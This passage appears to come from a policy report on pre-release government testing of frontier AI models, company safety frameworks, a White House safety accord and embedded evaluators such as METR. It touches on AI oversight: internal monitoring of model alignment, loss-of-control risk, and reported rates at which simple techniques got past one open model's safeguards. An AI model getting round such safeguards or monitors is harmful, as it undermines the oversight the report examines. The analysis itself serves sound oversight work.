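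It is more plausible that government testers influenced the pause on general release. AISI and CAISI have examined Anthropic's filters for years and have found weaknesses in them. Anthropic had also learned from the Fable 5 episode how much trouble a bypass could cause. But it is not publicly known whether any particular government result led to the pause, or to the 14-day wait, which deals with a risk that neither body has published much about.

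Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. This objection is stronger against an industry-wide slowdown, which might preserve Anthropic's lead, than against a delay that only Anthropic bears. But it also applies to the November measures, because Anthropic decides when its filters have improved enough and so can end the pause whenever it likes.

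Amodei describes the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". For now they are management decisions, and a government should not treat them as permanent parts of Anthropic's safety framework. His proposed legislation would go further by requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and by limiting the speed of AI development.

### Have frameworks changed because of government access?

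Companies revised their frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026, and some of the revisions look like responses to government access. Revisions made before June 2, 2026, however, could not have been responses to the 30-day review, because President Trump signed the order that created it, Executive Order 14409, on that date.

| Revision | Relevant change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Before the order |
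| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Before the order |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Introduced regular Risk Reports and separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry | Before the order |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm | Before the order |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up research | After the order |
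| OpenAI, August 2026 | Promised to bring together safeguards for training and deployment | After the order, with no new text yet |

The 30-day review cannot have caused the four earlier revisions, though the access agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 might have influenced their own revisions. The two later revisions came after the order, but neither company gave the order as the reason.

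Companies have practical reasons to move their cyber thresholds towards the classified one that the NSA uses to designate models. A company with a different threshold has to plan for two sets of rules, and the NSA probably knows more than any developer about how well important networks are defended. But companies are not allowed to see the NSA's threshold, so they cannot copy it. A company could estimate the threshold by submitting several models and noting which ones the NSA designates, although it might not be free to publish what it learned. In that case, customers and researchers could not check whether the company had followed its own framework.

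No public revision of a safety framework shows a company adopting the NSA's standard. Anthropic amended its policy five weeks after the order but did not add a cyber threshold. If companies adopt the standard, they will probably do so in internal release plans, where outsiders are unlikely to notice.

The review could also make companies start testing earlier. A company that wants to launch on a fixed date and offer the full 30 days must have a model ready for officials at least a month before launch, so it has good reason to find serious problems before sharing the model. Officials weakened this incentive in August by encouraging companies to share models as close to release as possible, which a company can do without changing its testing schedule.

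Companies' actions since then have been mixed. OpenAI warned officials about Astra 27 days before its release, but AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before that model came out. The most relevant written change is Anthropic's move to Risk Reports every three to six months. A regular schedule makes officials more likely to have a recent assessment when a model arrives, but the main assessment may not coincide with a particular release. Anthropic adopted this schedule before the 30-day window existed.

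### Cyber risk, biology and loss of control

A review that designates models only for their cyber abilities gives companies a reason to put their best testers on cyber. A worrying cyber result could bring a month of government attention, but the order attaches no similar consequence to a worrying biology result. Cyber results are also easy to explain, such as a model breaking into a simulated network, and properly isolated tests can use realistic targets without endangering anyone. A biology team competing for the same staff and computing power may find it harder to justify its share.

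Release decisions in 2026 fit this prediction quite well. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because of their hacking capabilities, and OpenAI delayed Astra for the same reason. In 2025, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues reported that several new models had extra safeguards because of doubts about biological weapons.

The best objection is that this change has more to do with the models than with governments. Models' hacking ability improved dramatically in 2026, and a sensible company would have paid more attention to it even if no government had asked. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats Mythos Preview as a turning point for cyber risk and expects biological risks and risks from autonomous AI to follow. If he is right, companies may shift their attention again even if the government's review stays the same.

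The written frameworks do not show a shift towards cyber either. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, and Google DeepMind's 2025 addition was about manipulation. Anthropic's November measures were mainly about alignment, security and the speed of AI research. Government access may still affect how much companies spend on each kind of test, but companies publish too little about their testing budgets for outsiders to tell.

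### Outside testing as a condition of release

Some critics of the present system want companies to promise not to release a powerful model until an outside body has tested it. Such a promise would prevent a company from dropping the tests when a competitor is about to launch. It would also help the company's safety staff, who could point to a written rule instead of arguing for a delay each time.

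The White House's September request to hold new models back from AISI shows the main difficulty with making release depend on a single tester. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework had required AISI's tests before release, the White House could have delayed a launch by continuing to object. A staff shortage at the testing body could also delay a launch. A better rule would accept tests from any of several qualified testers and let the company proceed after a fixed period if none of them was available.

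No major framework has made government testing a general condition of release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without testing by the UK's AISI, so it evidently did not consider that testing essential. Its policy requires an external reviewer for some heavily redacted Risk Reports, but the reviewer only examines the company's evidence, and the release does not require the reviewer's approval.

The clearest change has come through a voluntary accord with the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) adds that some of the audits are external and that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. An audit can establish that a company followed its procedures even when those procedures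 are poor. The accord makes outside scrutiny more normal, but it doesn't necessarily let anyone test a model before release.

### Could government review weaken companies' own commitments?

A company that expects a government to examine its model may put less effort into its own tests. It might also defend a risky release more easily by pointing out that officials had seen the model and raised no objection. Economists call this moral hazard, when people take less care because someone else shares the consequences. It would be particularly harmful here because government testers may have only a few days and often depend on the company's own tests to know where to look.

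Companies have weakened some commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both allow for competitors' actions. These changes concern competition and came before the 30-day review, so they do not show that companies are relying on government testing.

The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, after officials had reportedly raised no objection to its release, is also a reason for companies not to treat official silence as protection. Contrary to the prediction, Anthropic imposed restrictions in November that no known government rule required.

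Moral hazard can also affect a government, which may do less because it trusts companies to check themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms for companies as "police yourselves". If companies rely on government tests while officials rely on companies' internal controls, both may overlook the same problem. A framework can reduce this risk by requiring the company to record the conclusion of its own assessment before it sees the government's results.

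### How much time does early access buy?

Testing before release is partly meant to give defenders time to prepare before attackers have similar tools. Many attackers will get those tools from open-weight models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The government's 30 days are only about 15% of that lag:

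30 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.15

where 198 days is roughly six and a half months.

The lag between closed and open models may be shorter when it matters most. Epoch's estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares the best open model available in October with closed models from six to seven months earlier. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, only four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities. Defenders who planned for the next model using a lag of six to seven months could therefore be a month or two late.

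The lag is even shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models. General ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill, so this does not contradict Epoch's estimate, but it is a reason not to count on six months every time.

The 30 days also do not simply add to the defenders' time. Under the executive order, government access comes before release to other trusted partners, such as banks and utilities. Suppose a model is ready on March 1 and a similar open model will appear on September 15, 198 days later. If the developer holds the model back from its partners during a full 30-day review, they have:

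198 − 30 = 168 days

The review has delayed the partners' access by a month. The government may make up for this by using the model to secure its own systems or by warning companies about flaws it finds. The delay may also slow the open model's development, if its developer would have learned from the closed model's answers. But if neither happens, the partners would be better off getting the model on March 1, at the same time as the government.

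### What defenders can do before an open model arrives

Defenders can use the model to search their own software for flaws, write fixes and install them. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding so many creates a great deal of work, because someone has to confirm each flaw and fix it without breaking anything else.

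A software company that received 200 serious reports and could fix 10 a week would fix about 43 in 30 days. In the 168 days from the example above, it could fix all 200 in the first 20 weeks and still have four weeks for customers to install the last updates. The month of government access is therefore useful mainly for finding the most urgent flaws and planning the rest of the work.

The work can also help attackers if companies publish fixes too early. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The AI model GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that a victim would only have to load a web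 page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

A software maker therefore cannot count on the full six months once it starts publishing fixes. It can reduce the danger by releasing each update as soon as possible after the fix becomes public, or by keeping the details private until the update is ready. Operators of hospitals and power stations often cannot restart their systems at short notice, so they may need other protections in the meantime, such as disconnecting vulnerable equipment from the internet.

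The people who fix vulnerabilities may already be close to their limit. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October and cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain. He thinks this may be a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. That is plausible, but giving more organisations early access to a model will help less if they are all waiting for the same few engineers.

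When a comparable open model is released, its safeguards may offer little protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The US center published its own assessment of the model on September 17, after the release, when a bad result could be used for little more than warning defenders.

### Internal use begins before the review

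A release-based review has little influence over what a company does with a model during development. For example, government tests shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident.

The US framework limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, which should reduce the risk of theft or misuse in that period. But the company may have used the model freely for months before then. If using a new model for research doubled the company's rate of AI progress for three months, the company would make six months' worth of normal progress before the government began its review. By the end of the 30 days, the company might have a better model in development, and the government's results would describe a model that was no longer the company's most dangerous.

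Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closer to dealing with this problem. It delays the use most likely to speed up AI development, and it starts when the company has a new model, whether or not a release is planned. If Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI access on the first day, they would have ten weekdays to test the model before the company used it for capabilities research. That is half the EU's standard of 20 business days, so it might be enough to discover some dangerous abilities but not to rule them out.

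The testers would need to prepare the secure environment and their tasks before the model was ready, or they could lose much of the two weeks to technical problems. They would also have to repeat some tests later, because the model might change a lot before release. This extra work seems reasonable for a model that could automate a large part of AI research. It would be harder to justify for every minor version, so Anthropic would need to define which models qualify and tell the testers when one was coming.

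## Publishing the results and checking the testers

When a government tests a model, the developer and a few officials usually learn the result first, and often nobody else learns it. Customers, legislators and other governments then have to decide whether to trust a check they did not see. They can reasonably trust it if the tester has the skill and money to find a problem and can report one without suffering for it. Someone other than the developer must also be able to read the findings. CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it has experience, but it falls short on most of the other conditions.

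### CAISSI's budget, leadership and silence

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 25 people:

$10 million ÷ $400,000 = 25

That would leave nothing for computing or for building test networks, and those 25 people would have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks at five companies. On the same assumption, AISI could employ about 200. The comparison is rough because CAISI can also draw on specialists from other agencies, though they have their own work to do.

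CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now also its acting director. Someone filling in while running a much larger organisation would find it harder than a permanent director to defend a finding that a company or another part of the government didn't welcome.

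The center then mostly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August. On September 17 the center published an assessment of GLM-5.3, but that is a Chinese open-weight model whose developer has no agreement with CAISSI. Outsiders have had no comparable assessment of the American models that CAISSI examines before release.

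The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so a buyer can compare two manufacturers without trusting either. A company choosing between two AI models has to rely on AISI's reports, if there are any, or on what the developers choose to share.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISSI. In November, two former officials told the Associated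 Press that the new reporting line was informal. CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

Critics have some grounds to worry that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump. Cairncross's office also made the September request that kept new models from AISI. Under the new arrangement, an official who helps decide who may have a model would also supervise people who test it.

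The pressure could also work against the companies. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic before it forced Fable 5 off the market, and an official looking for a reason to restrict a company might want CAISSI to describe a danger in stronger terms. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding in either direction, but informal supervision leaves few records, so outsiders would probably not find out if someone had.

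Others think the move could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because good testing achieves little if decision-makers ignore it, and the June executive order let the NSA director decide which models are covered. A White House official told The Information that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

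Both views could be right, since the access that gives CAISSI influence also makes it easier to pressure. The best sign of independence would be a published finding that embarrassed an American company or the administration, but there has been none since the move. The White House could reassure people more quickly with a written rule that CAISSI's technical staff decide what a test found and that any official who wants a change must ask in writing.

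### What a government can safely publish

Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network may show attackers which methods work, and a report on an unfixed jailbreak is close to a set of instructions. CAISI also does some of its testing in classified settings and may not be legally able to publish those results.

Publishing a full report lets readers find its weaknesses. AISI's December report on the Astra models disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access, so readers could discount the result a little. If AISI had published only the conclusion that the models solved its hardest network, outsiders could not have made that adjustment.

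A summary that leaves out the method of attack can keep much of this benefit. It could list the model version, safeguards in place, number of attempts, computing budget and result. The agency could also delay publication. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar period would work for most weaknesses in safeguards.

Confidential briefings to legislators suit results too sensitive to publish even in summary, such as a finding that depends on secret knowledge of weapons. Members of Congress can question the testers and change their budget. But they have few technical staff, hear mostly what the briefer chooses to tell them, and cannot repeat it to voters. A briefing offers little protection against political pressure if the officials who give it also supervise the testers.

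A sensible policy would use all three: a summary of every evaluation by default, a full report once publishing it is safe, and a briefing for whatever has to stay secret. Even if CAISI withheld every individual result, it could publish how many evaluations it had completed and how often it had disagreed with the developer. Companies could then no longer mislead people by mentioning only the favourable results. AISI has kept publishing results on the models that are best at hacking, so security alone probably does not explain the American halt.

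### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Companies have also agreed to checks by non-government bodies. The voluntary accord that six of them signed with the White House on September 29, 2026, contains a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four steps, which Mascellino describes:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
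2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first step applies during training, which the government's 30-day review does not cover. But the external auditor examines the controls, not the model's abilities, so a model that could break into a hospital's network might pass an audit if the company monitored it properly. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and none of the four steps includes sending it to the government or the public.

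Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft did not, though it has an agreement with CAISSI. The five companies whose agreements CAISSI has announced do not include Meta or Nvidia. An auditor that Meta hires may therefore become one of the main outside checks on Meta's closed models in the United States.

The administration announced no way to enforce the commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The same article quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian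 Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but also thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by December 31 each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

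Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That is fair, because anyone will now be able to check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could agree to a scope of work without knowing the standards it will apply.

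### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further than the accord requires. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to six staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and it requires them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

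Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The level of access is similar, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticising the company, though its findings so far do not suggest that it has held back.

METR now has a much stronger right to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and the terms at the time let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but readers of published reviews could not have known whether it had blocked others. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic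 has done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

OpenAI (2026) followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a finding published a month after launch comes too late for customers deciding whether to adopt the model. The agreed scope matters even more, because assessors cannot report on what they are not allowed to examine.

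| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Internal Risk Report | Veto, or redaction of any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access | Redaction of non-public information, which METR may disclose; no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More than over METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; may request delays |

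Hosting assessors also creates a security risk, because they know a company's secrets and sometimes store them on their computers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information. It deserves credit for publishing this, but holding secrets from both Anthropic and OpenAI makes the nonprofit an attractive target.

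### How METR corrected Anthropic's August report

METR's work at Anthropic is the best public example of an outsider correcting a company's self-report. Anthropic had reported how close it was to its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is double the normal pace.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is only 1.5% below the threshold:

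(2 − 1.97) ÷ 2 = 0.015

Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, so its public statement was not false. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5%, and a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

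METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

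METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure, an index that combines benchmark results, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

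Outsiders cannot easily choose between these explanations. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a good reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

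Trusting METR is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer. Its earlier work also suggests it reads companies' evidence critically. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

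Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's November reports. One reason was its overall rate of progress, which METR had measured. METR may therefore have influenced the decision, but the timing does not prove it.

Government testers with access only to a model could not have made this correction, because no set of hacking or biology tasks would reveal the speed of a company's research. That speed depends on how the company's staff work and how its models have improved over time. METR found the problem in the August report partly by reading a document that Anthropic had already written.

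### Objections from auditors and researchers

Professional auditors think the White House accord leaves too much open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and, where appropriate, accreditation.

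Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably benefit from such rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor at A-LIGN, acknowledges a similar interest by noting that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The criticism is still sound, because when a company chooses and pays its own auditor and nobody sets a minimum standard, auditors have a reason to compete on low prices and lenient audits.

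Strict accreditation could cause a different problem if it favoured firms that know how to audit procedures over people who know how to test models. METR's most useful finding depended on understanding how AI progress works. Desai partly recognises this, since she thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary.

Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Rules about auditors' qualifications would not solve this. Cotra would rather companies publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can debate it and gradually develop standards.

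Her argument is strongest for loss of control and weaker for cyber capabilities, where AISI can at least watch a model break into a network. The redactions in METR's report also show a risk of more transparency, because publishing the evidence that would best settle the argument could help competitors move faster.

Finding enough qualified people may be difficult under any system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI so that the state can verify what companies disclose under SB 53. The field is small, as the report's contributors illustrate. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives companies' reports.

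Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation funded by American brokers, but it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI testing body with similar powers would be much stronger than an assessor that works only when companies invite it, but without those powers it would mostly be a way for companies to check each other.

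### Matching the claim to the tester

Government testers are best placed to check what a model can do, particularly when the test needs secret knowledge or when officials want to compare several companies' models. Independent assessors inside a company are better placed to check how the company behaves and what it knows.

| Developer's claim | Better tester | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give expert help with a biological or chemical weapon | Government | Cleared staff can judge whether an answer would really help |
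| The model can break into well-defended networks | Government | It can run the same test on competitors' models |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Government, in repeated rounds | Testers can attack each repair and compare companies |
| AI has not doubled the pace of the company's research | Assessor inside the company | The evidence is in internal data and interviews |
| The company ran its own tests properly and reported the worst results | Assessor inside the company | It can read logs and compare private reports with public ones |
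| The model stays within its limits when staff use it | Assessor inside the company | It can examine months of real use, including models the company never releases |

Some claims need checking by both an assessor inside the company and a government. If a developer states that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the assessor can look for successful runs that the developer left out, while the government runs tests that the developer has not seen. This works only if the two can share what they learn, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor the accord's four steps provides for that.

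Anthropic could start by giving CAISI and AISI the unredacted version of METR's November report under a confidentiality agreement. It redacted some of the evidence because that evidence could help other AI developers, but neither agency develops competing models. Anthropic might hesitate to send the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, material that could support another export restriction. AISI may therefore be the easier recipient, if the White House does not object again.
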